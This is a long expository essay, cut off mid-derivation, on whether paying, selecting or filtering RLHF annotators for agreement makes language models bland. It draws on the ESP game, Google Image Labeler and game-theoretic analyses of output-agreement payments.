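# Agreement-based feedback as a cause of bland, generic output in reward-trained language models

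## The hypothesis and the training process it concerns

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can in principle answer an open request in any number of ways, but many of them keep returning to a few answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give the example of a model that was asked five times to "Tell me a joke about coffee" and told the same joke each time (the coffee files a police report because it got mugged). Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT. Over 90% of them were the same 25 jokes, according to *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), a paper on humour generation.

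Language models are trained on the choices of annotators, whom developers pay to choose between pairs of responses. Developers commonly screen, pay or filter these annotators by how well they agree with other people. One hypothesis about why models produce bland output is that this pushes annotators towards the choice others would expect, which tends to be the safe, generic response, and that training on such choices narrows the range of what a model says. The hypothesis has a precedent in the ESP game, an online image-labelling game in which two strangers scored only by typing the same word.

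A repeated joke is weak evidence for this hypothesis, because a model can repeat jokes without any training on human choices between responses. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ten attempts at a funny joke by a model that had learned only by imitating example texts. Four were about a chicken at a séance and three were about why scientists don't trust atoms. Going through the stages of training in order shows where human agreement could enter and where it couldn't.

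### From base model to assistant

A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The base model learns to continue documents, so it doesn't reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are a common kind of text.

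The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses to example prompts, token by token. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose recipe Lambert treats as canonical, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage.

Human preferences come in only after this step. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the one they prefer. A preference pair consists of the prompt, two responses, and which of the two the annotator preferred. Annotators cannot read every response a model produces in training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response.

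The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are two responses to it, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that an annotator chooses $A$ over $B$. The rewards for the two responses are $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $e$ is the constant 2.718… Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the pairs, which amounts to making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

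This formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, which is larger when annotators' choices are more lopsided. If 60% of annotators choose $A$, the fitted difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If 80% choose $A$, it is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. So a pay rule that moved annotators from 60–40 to 80–20 would more than triple the difference, even if nobody liked $A$ any better.

In the last stage the developer optimises the language model against the reward model. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Left unchecked it tends to go wrong, since the reward model is only a proxy for what people want and a model can find text that scores well for bad reasons. Developers therefore penalise departures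 from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before this stage. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference policy. The first term is the average reward over the model's own responses. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those responses; it is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The positive number $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts.

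This problem has an exact solution. Lambert's derivation divides the objective by $\beta$ and rearranges it into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that doesn't depend on $\pi$ at all. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the best $\pi$ is that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

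The formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e$ raised to the reward over $\beta$. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of those products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Mathematically, the hypothesis relies mostly on the way this formula amplifies preferences when $\beta$ is small. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and annotators prefer one by the 80–20 margin above, the optimal model at $\beta = 1$ produces them in the ratio 4 to 1, matching the annotators' choices. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is 4 to the tenth power, about a million to one. A real training run may not reach the optimum, so these ratios show the direction in which training pushes the model rather than predict the result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the preference pairs without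 a separate reward model, but it has the same objective, so the formula also applies.

Lambert describes RLHF as only one part of the training that now follows the base model, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Language models also now supply the preferences in most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training, although Lambert says the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human agreement can therefore directly affect only part of the training.

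### Generic responses and repeated responses

People who complain about bland models conflate generic responses with low output diversity, though either can occur without the other. A response is generic if it is highly predictable from the prompt and would fit many other prompts equally well. Output diversity is how much repeated responses to the same prompt differ from one another, so measuring it requires several responses.

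Suppose two models are each asked "How do I get better at chess?" three times. The first gives generic but fairly diverse answers: "Practise a little every day", "Set yourself small goals" and "Learn from your mistakes". All three would apply equally well to learning the guitar or Spanish. The second model says each time to play through rook endings from master games with one side's moves covered up, and guess each move. Its answers have almost no diversity, but they aren't generic, because the advice is specific to chess.

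By this standard, the coffee joke is a case of low diversity. It may well be the most predictable joke about coffee, but it depends on a pun about mugs and wouldn't suit a request about an octopus. Measured diversity also depends on which responses count as the same. Jentzsch and Kersting had 348 jokes left after removing exact duplicates from their 1,008. Ignoring opening phrases and formatting reduced that to 128, and grouping different wordings of the same pun produced the list of 25.

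The distinction matters because annotators see only two responses at a time, not the range of responses the model would give if asked again, so no one in this process judges diversity. An agreement incentive could make annotators favour the more generic response in a pair, and this is the first effect to look for. Loss of diversity would have to arise indirectly, when optimisation concentrates the model's output on the kinds of responses annotators preferred.

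### Payment, selection and filtering

Developers have a decent reason to care about agreement. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a choice between two poems, unlike an image of a dog, usually has no correct label. A developer therefore can't simply check an annotator's work against the truth, and the obvious substitute is other people's answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this substitute suits only some purposes. If annotators stand in for the designers or report on matters of fact, agreement suggests that they have converged on a real standard. If their job is to represent the tastes of a population, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and measures of agreement are inappropriate.

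From here on, "agreement incentive" means any rule that makes an annotator's pay, continued work or influence on the data depend on matching other people's answers. Such rules come in three forms that work quite differently.

Under payment for matching, an annotator earns money for giving the same answer as somebody else. Liu and colleagues analyse a contract of this kind, with a base salary and a bonus for passing a test, which can be agreement with an expert on a sample of items. Their model is theoretical and doesn't record what laboratories pay. In it, the chance of agreement on an item is $(1 + \bar{c}\eta)/2$, where $\eta$ is the share of items that the annotator treats with care and $\bar{c}$ measures how closely the annotator's preferences align with the expert's. Because this chance depends only on the product of the two, someone who is careful on every item but has unusual tastes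 ($\eta = 1$, $\bar{c} = 0.4$) agrees 70% of the time, and so does someone with conventional tastes who answers half the items at random ($\eta = 0.5$, $\bar{c} = 0.8$). The careful annotator could agree more often by guessing what the expert would say. The hypothesis depends on annotators doing this, but the model only lets them report their own preference or choose at random. Liu and colleagues prefer a different test, in which annotators label some items twice and have to match their own earlier answers. That isn't an agreement incentive in the sense used here, since it doesn't involve anyone else's answer.

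Some developers use agreement to select annotators. Coyne reports that OpenAI, when hiring for InstructGPT, applied a "soft" rejection to candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, wrote in 2022 that they did not filter workers by agreement. Selection need not change anyone's answers, since people hired for their similar judgement will sincerely give similar answers. But if annotators know that their continued work depends on their agreement score, selection starts to act as an incentive, like payment.

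Filtering happens after annotation. The developer drops pairs on which annotators disagreed, or gives less weight to the annotators who disagree most with the others, and trains on what remains. The closest measurements are of a related filter, which tests whether annotators are consistent in their own judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. Because the "slightly better" judgements were the unstable ones, the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had found one response "much better". Filters like these mostly remove pairs on which people have only a slight preference. A filter on agreement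 between people would presumably do so too, and would also remove pairs on which people hold firm but opposite views.

### The causal chain

Put together, the hypothesis is a chain of four claims, and any one of them can be false while the others hold.

1. Annotators report the answer they expect others to give. This fails if they don't know how the developer will check them, or if guessing is more trouble than just saying what they think. Selection and filtering can get round the failure, since they favour majority answers without anyone having to guess.

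2. The expected answer is the generic one. It might not be. An annotator whose work is checked by a researcher with a dislike of platitudes does best by picking the specific response. On a factual question the expected answer is usually the correct one, and agreement does no harm.

3. The reward model learns to score generic responses higher. For that, the pairs have to differ in how generic they are; two equally bland responses teach it nothing on the point. It may also pick up some other regularity in the choices. Lambert lists several that are known to get into preference data, among them a liking for long answers and for certain formatting.

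4. Optimisation enlarges the preference. The formula for the optimum shows how this can happen when $\beta$ is small, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a version of it for groups whose preferences conflict. With a large $\beta$ the model stays near the reference policy and the effect is slight.

The last two claims could be true even without an incentive for agreement. Annotators who prefer familiar text, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias, would give the reward model much the same choices to learn from. And in the one model family that they tracked through training, most of the drop in diversity came during SFT, before the models were trained on any preference pairs.

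## Generic labels and taboo words in the ESP game

The first two claims in the chain are that people give the answer they expect others to give, and that the expected answer is the generic one. Both are hard to check with preference data, because annotators can only pick between two existing responses. In the ESP game, players could type any word they liked, but they scored only if a stranger typed it too. Their guesses show fairly directly which words people choose under that rule, and how they react when a designer tries to push them towards other words.

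### The rules

Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon University built the ESP game to get people to label pictures for fun. Search engines at the time mostly inferred what a picture showed from the text around it. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) gives the example of a Google search for "car" whose first result was a map of Chicago in a file named car.gif.

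The ESP game randomly pairs strangers who can't communicate and shows both the same picture. Each types a series of guesses, and they agree once both have typed the same string, even if at different times. If one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other types "handbag" and then "purse", the agreed word is "purse". A pair has two and a half minutes to get through 15 pictures. Every agreement earns points, and agreeing on all 15 earns a large bonus. To skip a picture, both players have to press the pass button. Games with this design are called output-agreement games.

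Von Ahn and Dabbish told the players only to "think like each other" and type the same string. The players describe the picture because that is the easiest way for two strangers to agree on a string.

The word a pair agrees on becomes a label for the picture, and von Ahn and Dabbish ignored all the other guesses. They could also require more than one pair to agree on a word before it counted. The threshold could be as high as 40, but in the version they ran it was one.

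Once accepted, a label becomes a taboo word for that picture. Later pairs see it listed beside the picture and may not enter it, its singular or plural, or any phrase that contains it. The list grows as more pairs agree, and the game displays up to six taboo words. When pairs keep passing on a picture because the list has become too long, the game removes the picture for several months.

Von Ahn and Dabbish designed the game with taboo words for two reasons. Players often agree first on the most general labels, such as "man" or "picture", and von Ahn and Dabbish expected them to be more specific once those labels were banned. Taboo words also guaranteed that each picture would collect many different labels.

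### Whether the labels were accurate

In the ESP game's first four months online, to December 2003, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. Von Ahn and Dabbish checked the labels' accuracy in three ways.

They first picked ten labels at random, including "dog", "stamp" and "smiling", and found that every picture with one of these labels made sense for it. Next they asked 15 people to type the six words that best described each of 20 pictures. For every picture, the 15 people between them typed at least five of the game's six labels, and the three words they typed most often were all among the game's labels. Finally, another 15 people judged the first six labels the game had produced for each of 20 pictures. On average, they would have used 5.1 of the six to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and they thought only 0.1 had nothing to do with it.

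The three checks provide good evidence that the labels were accurate but hardly any that they were informative, since "man" would pass all three on any photograph of a man.

The second check also raises a problem for the hypothesis, because the 15 people who described the pictures had no partner to match, and their most common words were still the game's words. Perhaps the game only collected what people would have typed anyway. The check doesn't settle this, because counting the most common words among 15 people also selects for agreement. Each of them may also have typed something more specific that nobody else thought of, but von Ahn and Dabbish didn't report those words.

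### The labels in Google's version

Google ran its own version, Google Image Labeler, from 2006 to 2011. At first a game lasted 90 seconds and every match earned 100 points, however generic the word. Players noticed this weakness within weeks. A blog post titled *Google Image Labeler* (2006) gives the example of a player who recognises Charles Darwin in a picture. The partner probably won't, so they will agree on "man". The post also quotes the top score, 26 matches in 90 seconds, by a pair in which one player had chosen a username that told partners which word to type.

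Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber studied the labels more systematically in *Rethinking the ESP Game* (2009). As Steinmayr explains in a diploma thesis on labelling games, Google hadn't published the labels, so the researchers copied the taboo words that the game displayed, which Google called "off-limits" words. They collected these words for about 14,500 pictures.

Many labels were redundant. Of the 496 pictures with the label "guy", 81% also had the label "man", and 68% of the 85 pictures with "clouds" also had "sky". A rule against plurals and phrases doesn't exclude synonyms, so when "man" is off-limits, both players can see that "guy" is still allowed. Colours made up over 10% of all off-limits labels, and "black" alone accounted for 3.3% of label occurrences. Players tended to enter general labels such as "building" rather than specific ones such as "terraced house".

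Robertson and colleagues attribute all this to the odds of a match. A player who knows that the tree in a picture is an oak gains little by typing "oak", because the partner is much likelier to type "tree", "leaves" or "green". (Jain and Parkes proved a version of this for a simplified game, as the next section explains.) Robertson and colleagues point out that none of these labels is wrong. But Microsoft's image search already returned 150 million results for "car", so another image correctly labelled "car" added little.

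### A program that never saw the picture

If the labels are that predictable, a program should be able to guess them without the picture. Robertson and colleagues wrote a program that uses only the list of taboo words to rank the words in its vocabulary by how likely each is to be the next label.

Write $T$ for the set of words on the list and $t$ for a candidate. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(t \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid t)\,P(t)}{P(T)}$$

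The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it. $P(t)$ is easy to estimate: count how often $t$ occurs among the labels collected so far, and divide by the total number of labels. $P(T \mid t)$, the probability of finding exactly these words on the list given that $t$ comes next, is harder, because most combinations of words turn up too rarely to count. The program therefore assumes that, once $t$ is given, the words on the list are independent of each other. This assumption is what makes the model a "naive" Bayes model. It is false, but it replaces one probability that nobody could estimate with a product of several that are easy:

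$$P(t \mid T) \propto P(t) \prod_{s \in T} \tilde{P}(s \mid t)$$

To get $P(s \mid t)$, the program takes all the lists that contain $t$ and finds the share in which $s$ came before it. Two words that had never occurred together would make the whole product zero, so the researchers blended in $P(s)$, the share of all lists that contain $s$:

$$\tilde{P}(s \mid t) = 0.15\,P(s \mid t) + 0.85\,P(s)$$

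They chose the weight of 0.85 by trying out values on separate data.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose "dog" makes up 2% of all labels and "clouds" 1.5%. With an empty list, the program would try "dog" first. Now suppose the list contains "sky", which appears on 10% of all lists. "Sky" comes before "clouds" on 60% of the lists with "clouds", and before "dog" on 2% of the lists with "dog". The blended probabilities are 0.175 for "clouds" and 0.088 for "dog". Multiplying these by the words' overall frequencies gives 0.0026 for "clouds" and 0.0018 for "dog", so the program would now try "clouds" first.

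The researchers slowed the program to one word every 4.4 seconds (human players took 5.1) and entered it in Google's game with random human partners. In one game, the off-limits list contained "car" and "suv", and the program tried "wheels" and "vehicle" before matching its partner on "truck", for 120 points. Over 205 test games, it matched its partner on 69% of 1,335 pictures, and on 81% of the 1,105 of those that had at least one off-limits word.

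By subtraction, the program can have matched on only about 26 of the 230 pictures that had no taboo words, or roughly one in ten. Those pictures may have differed in other ways, but the program's matches seem to have depended almost entirely on the taboo list, which was meant to get players past the obvious words.

The program had about four tries at each picture, and only 17% of the words it entered matched. But matches typically came on the human's second word, so the program didn't succeed by waiting for its partners to run through every word they could think of. The paper doesn't report how often two humans match on such pictures, so it's hard to know whether the program's 81% is better or worse than ordinary play.

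### How much each new label added

Robertson and colleagues also measured how much information each label carried, given the labels already there. A label carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned it in advance. A label with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10. If all 4,958 words in the data were equally likely, each label would carry 12.3 bits. The average is 9.3 bits when the calculation uses the words' real frequencies but ignores earlier labels.

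The researchers applied this measure to the labels that successive pairs agreed on for a picture, and separately to the guesses a single player typed for a picture, including those that never matched.

| Average information, in bits | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted labels, in the order they joined the list | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| One player's guesses, in the order of typing | 8.7 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 11.7 (5th and later) |

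A player who keeps typing starts with obvious words and moves on to less predictable ones, but the accepted labels become more predictable. Under the model, a label's information falls from 9.2 bits (a probability of about 1 in 590) to 7.5 bits (about 1 in 180) by the fifth label.

Von Ahn and Dabbish hoped that taboo words would move pairs from labels like "man" to more specific ones, as happens with a single player. The list does force each pair to find a new word, but they look for the easiest one still available, and the turn ends as soon as they match. If a player would have typed "terraced house" on the sixth guess, the turn usually ends before then, and if it doesn't, the partner probably hasn't typed it. The matching rule thus discards the informative words among the players' guesses. In the previous section's terms, this is filtering as much as payment, because the rule would discard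 the rarer words even if players typed whatever came to mind without considering their partners.

Some of the fall in the first row would probably happen without any game, because words for the same picture tend to occur together. A careful cataloguer who wrote "tree", then "oak", then "acorn" would also become easier to predict. A high number of bits also doesn't make a label good. A word that isn't in the model's training data gets the same probability as the rarest word that is, so a typing mistake counts as highly informative. Such mistakes may account for some of the 11.7 bits at the end of the second row.

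### Taboo words as a shared clue

When the taboo list is visible, two players who are strangers to each other share the list as well as the picture. *Don't Look Here* (Bodoff and Vaknin, 2013) tested whether sharing the list steers players towards words related to the ones on it.

Bodoff and Vaknin built two versions of the game and randomly assigned each of 40 volunteers to one. Each of the 15 pictures started with two or three taboo words, chosen from the descriptions that four research assistants had rated as the best fit, and any word that three pairs matched on was added to the list. Both versions banned the same words, but in one the players saw the list, while in the other they found out that a word was taboo only if they typed it. Bodoff and Vaknin then scored how close words were in meaning using WordNet, a database that organises English words by their senses. On their scale, "dog"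 and "animal" score 0.76, and "dog" and "pencil" score 0.16.

Players who could see the list of taboo words used words slightly more similar to those on it, with an average similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.18 when the list was hidden. Each picture's final labels were also more similar to one another, at 0.24 compared with 0.17. Showing players the list therefore reduced the variety it was meant to produce.

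These differences are small and come from a small experiment. The first comparison treats 572 combinations of player and picture as independent, although they came from only 40 people, so its p-value of less than 0.001 is probably too low. The second compares the same 15 pictures under two conditions and is significant only at the 5% level.

The effect could come from priming, in which seeing "dog" simply brings "animal" to mind. It could also be strategic, with a player choosing "animal" because they guess that their partner, who is looking at the same list, will think of it too. The first experiment couldn't separate these explanations. In a follow-up, *Priming Effects and Strategic Influences in Social Tagging*, Bodoff and Vaknin (2016) found clear evidence of the deliberate strategy. They found no priming in an experiment designed to detect it, though a further study suggested that priming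 can occur when people use the earlier labels rather than just see them.

That supports the first claim of the chain fairly well. Players who earned points for matching used whatever public information they had to work out what a stranger would probably type. An annotator who never sees anyone else's answers has less information, and would have to rely on a general sense of what most people say.

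### Attempts to get more specific labels

Google's first fix, in May 2007, was to replace the flat 100 points per match with 50 to 150 points, depending on how specific the word was. *Google Image Labeler Is More Exciting* (2007), a blog post about the change, quotes Google's example of a picture of a red corvette, for which "red car" or "corvette" would earn more than "car". According to the post, many players had realised that they could score easily with "man", "people" or "photo".

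Robertson and colleagues ran their program under the new scoring, so their results are a fair test of the fix. They could set the program to choose either the most likely match or the word with the highest expected score, and both settings chose the same first word in 95% of cases. When set to choose the most likely match, it averaged 104 points per match, slightly more than the old flat rate. The new scoring made little difference partly because Google's points were only weakly related to how rare a word was, and partly because the bonus was too small. If a partner is ten times as likely to type "tree" as "oak", "tree" at 50 points is a far better first guess than "oak" at 150.

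They proposed awarding points in proportion to a label's information instead, so that less predictable labels would score higher. The word "red" would earn few points on a picture already labeled "sunset" and "sky", where it is easy to predict, and more on one labeled "face" and "nose". Players could treat the game as a contest with the machine, which would respond to an obvious match with "Haha! I saw that coming!"

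How well this would work depends on the word. A guess's average score is the chance that the partner types it, multiplied by its bits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a sunset picture the model gives "red" a probability of one quarter, which is 2 bits, and that 30% of partners would type it. Guessing "red" is then worth 0.6 points. If the picture also has a sailboat, which the existing labels don't imply, "sailboat" might carry 10 bits. With 10% of partners typing it, it is worth 1 point and beats "red". But if there is an oak on the shore that only 2% of partners would name, "oak" at 10 bits is worth 0.2 points, and a sensible player leaves it out. Points for surprise could therefore bring out things that anyone can see and the existing labels don't imply, but they would do much less for knowledge that only one of the two players is likely to have.

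Robertson and colleagues also suggest letting an informative term such as "frigate bird" count immediately, while "black" would count only after ten seconds. Another of their suggestions is to hide the taboo words, reveal only how many there are, and give no points to a pair that matches on one of them. Steinmayr objects that failing for a reason they couldn't have foreseen would frustrate players and make them so cautious that they matched even less often. Robertson and colleagues left testing new scoring schemes with real players for later work.

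Von Ahn and Dabbish also suggested "theme rooms", where people who share an interest would label pictures on that subject. This does address the problem with "oak". A player loses by typing it because a random partner probably doesn't know trees, but among botanists it might be the obvious word. Similarly, random players will label photographs of a university's professors "man" or "woman", but students at that university might type the professors' names. Theme rooms would change who is paired together without changing the scoring. The tested version of the game didn't include them, so this too was only a proposal.

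*KissKissBan* (Ho, Chang and colleagues, 2009) added an opponent to the ESP game. Two players, the couple, try to match as in the original game, while a third, the blocker, tries to stop them. According to *Karido* (Steinmayr, Wieser and colleagues, 2011), the blocker has seven seconds before each round to type as many words as possible. The couple can't see these words, and they lose five seconds whenever either of them types a blocked word. If the couple match before time runs out, they gain points and the blocker loses some, and the reverse happens if they don't.

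In seven seconds, a blocker will mostly write down obvious words. The couple therefore need a word that will occur to both of them but didn't occur to the blocker. Because the list is hidden, they can't use it as a clue the way Bodoff and Vaknin's players did. Ho and colleagues tried the game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and surveyed 17 people about playing it. They concluded that it was fun and collected diverse labels efficiently. But diverse labels aren't necessarily specific. Adding "guy" to "man" increases the variety of labels without adding any information about the picture.

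Other designers dropped word matching. In Karido, both players see the same nine similar pictures in different orders. One player describes a chosen picture in short messages of up to three words, and the other has to find it. If all nine show a red car, "red" and "car" are useless, so the describer has to mention something else. Steinmayr and colleagues compared Karido with an ESP-style game that used the same database of artworks, and counted 2.0 new labels per round in Karido and 1.2 in the ESP-style game. This somewhat overstates Karido's advantage, since one of its rounds covers nine pictures and generally lasts longer than a round in other games.

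Harris (2020), in *ClueMeIn*, tested a similar design more directly against the ESP game. Two players see three to nine similar pictures, and one gives clues while the other guesses. The clue-giver earns more for clues that few others have used for that picture, and a clue becomes taboo after its third use. Harris had 16 students play the ESP game and 24 play ClueMeIn, using the same 473 pictures of subjects such as sailboats, waterfalls and churches. ClueMeIn produced 4,514 labels, and the ESP game produced 2,098.

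Most of that gap comes from the number of games played, which was 886 for ClueMeIn and 373 for the ESP game. The ESP players produced slightly more labels per game (5.6 against 5.1). But Harris stopped running each game when new labels had become rare, so the higher count also means that ClueMeIn kept producing new labels over more games.

The better evidence comes from a test of the labels' usefulness, in which ten other people tried to pick out the right picture from its labels alone. They succeeded 88.7% of the time with labels from ClueMeIn and 68.0% of the time with labels from the ESP game. Some of this advantage may be due to quantity, because ClueMeIn had collected more than twice as many labels per picture. Still, a label like "man" would fail this kind of test, though it would pass the accuracy checks of von Ahn and Dabbish.

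Rewarding distinctive labels has its own drawback. Harris shows two similar photographs for which the winning clues were "rocks" and "grass". Each word distinguishes its picture from the other but describes little of what the picture mainly shows. Harris addresses this by giving more weight to labels that more clue-givers used, which makes agreement a measure of quality again.

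## What payment for matching elicits

Suppose 80% of the players who see a picture think of the word "tree" and 30% think of "oak". If two players think independently, both think of "tree" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both think of "oak" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. So players think of "tree" less than three times as often as "oak", but a pair can match on "tree" about seven times as often, even if neither player is trying to match. Payment for matching strengthens this effect, because it gives a player who has thought of both words a reason to type "tree" first, and perhaps a reason not to bother thinking of "oak" at all.

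### Why players settle on common words

Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, modelled both of these decisions. In their model, a picture has a fixed set of relevant words, ranked by how common they are in English. Each player chooses between low and high effort. A low-effort player draws $d$ words at random from the most common part of the set, and a high-effort player draws them from the whole set. Either way, more common words are more likely to be drawn. The player then chooses what order to type the words in, without knowing the partner's effort or words. If a word is third on one list and fifth on the other, the match comes at step five.

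Jain and Parkes use the term "match-early preferences" for players who care only about how soon they match, not which word they match on. This fits the original ESP game, which has a time limit and gives the same points for every match. They proved that when players have these preferences, it is an equilibrium for both to choose low effort and type their most common words first. If one player does this, the other does strictly worse by doing anything else. The theorem holds for any word frequencies, unless all the words are equally common, and however strongly or weakly the players prefer an earlier match. It doesn't depend on players disliking effort, so they would avoid rare words even if thinking of them were effortless. Low effort is the best reply even to a high-effort partner, as long as that partner also types common words first.

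In their proof, Jain and Parkes start with any list that high effort could produce, such as "tree", "oak", "acorn". They cross out the words that low effort could never produce and keep drawing until the list is full again, which might give "tree", "green", "leaves". With both lists in order of frequency, each word on the new list is at least as common as the word in the same place on the old one. The chance of a match within the first $k$ words is therefore at least as high as before, for every $k$, so a player who wants early matches prefers the new list. Jain and Parkes then show that crossing out and redrawing produces each list with exactly the same probability as choosing low effort from the start, so low effort is equivalent to high effort with every rare word swapped for a common one.

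Other equilibria are possible. If all the words were equally common, any order would be an equilibrium, provided both players used it. But only two kinds of fixed order remain equilibria whatever the frequencies. One runs from the most common word to the least common, and the other matches it except that the last word is out of place.

Suppose the designer changes the scoring and removes the time pressure, so that players care only about which word they match on. They prefer rarer words, but any match is still better than none. Typing the most common words first is then never better than the alternatives and sometimes worse. If two players make the same effort, typing the rarest words first is an equilibrium, and neither would want to change even after seeing the other's list.

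High effort is harder to elicit, because a rare word earns nothing unless the partner has it too. Jain and Parkes proved that high effort with rare words first is an equilibrium if points rise fast enough as words get rarer. If a high-effort partner is k times as likely to have one word as the next rarer word in the ranking, the rarer word has to earn at least k times as many points. So if the partner is ten times as likely to have "tree" as "oak", "oak" has to earn at least ten times as many points, far more than Google's scoring allowed.

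This requirement is not very strict for ordinary English. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k^s$, with $s$ close to 1. If $s$ is at most 1, it is enough to give one point for the most common word, two for the next, and so on. For example, the tenth word is at most twice as likely as the twentieth to be on the partner's list, and the twentieth earns exactly twice as many points. Points that at least double with each rank also work.

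However, the same scoring still leaves another equilibrium, in which both players make a low effort and type the rarest of their common words first. A player whose partner draws only common words can never match on a rare one, however many points it would earn. Awarding more points for rare words therefore makes high effort possible but doesn't ensure it. This scoring also requires the designer to know which words belong to the picture, which is what the game is supposed to find out. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding provisional points and raising them later, as more play reveals more words.

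### Common knowledge

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, studied what output-agreement payments can elicit from players in any task, not just the ESP game. In their example, a player recognises a woodcock but types "bird" because the other player may not know the species.

Waggoner and Chen describe a player's knowledge by the distinctions the player can draw. A birdwatcher can tell a woodcock from a snipe, while most people can only tell that both are birds. Something is common knowledge between two players if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. They proved that for any question there is an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that follows from their common knowledge alone. This is an equilibrium because both players can work out the answer from the same information, so they are certain to match, and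 a player who gives any other answer is certain to earn less.

In this equilibrium, the players don't report what only one of them knows. Their answer needn't be generic, since two players in a theme room for birdwatchers could both type "woodcock".

The result can also be worse than common knowledge. In Waggoner and Chen's example, two players each report whether X or Y is more likely to be correct, and earn 1 if they agree. There are three possible situations, and each player can tell only some of them apart.

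| Situation | Probability | Correct answer | Player 1 knows it is | Player 2 knows it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | X | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 35% | Y | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 25% | Y | 2 or 3 | 3 |

If player 2 is honest, they report X in situations 1 and 2, because situation 1 is more likely than situation 2 (40% to 35%), and Y in situation 3. When player 1 knows that it is situation 2 or 3, they are certain that the answer is Y. But there is a 58% chance (35 out of 60) that it is situation 2, in which player 2 reports X, so player 1 does better to report X too. Player 1 then reports X in every situation, and player 2's best reply is to do the same. As a result, no one ever reports Y, although it is correct 60% of the time and both players are certain of it in situation 3.

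This example assumes that the players reason through each other's replies perfectly, which few people paid by the item would do. But the first step, in which player 1 abandons an answer they are sure of, requires only a guess about what the other player will say.

Waggoner and Chen also proved that no payment rule can guarantee answers more specific than common knowledge if the designer can't check the answers and assumes nothing about what the players know. A rule that does better than simple matching therefore has to rely on an assumption about what the players know, and it may fail where that assumption is false.

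### Choosing between two responses

An annotator who compares two responses has no list of words to write or rank, so Jain and Parkes's theorems don't apply. The annotator also can't produce anything blander than the two responses shown. They can respond to the incentive only by reporting that they prefer the response they like less.

Suppose the annotator earns a bonus $m$ for making the same choice as a randomly chosen peer who sees the same pair. The annotator prefers B. Given that preference, and everything else they know about the pair, they think the peer will choose B with probability $q$. Reporting B earns $mq$ on average and reporting A earns $m(1-q)$, so honesty pays better when

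$$mq > m(1-q), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

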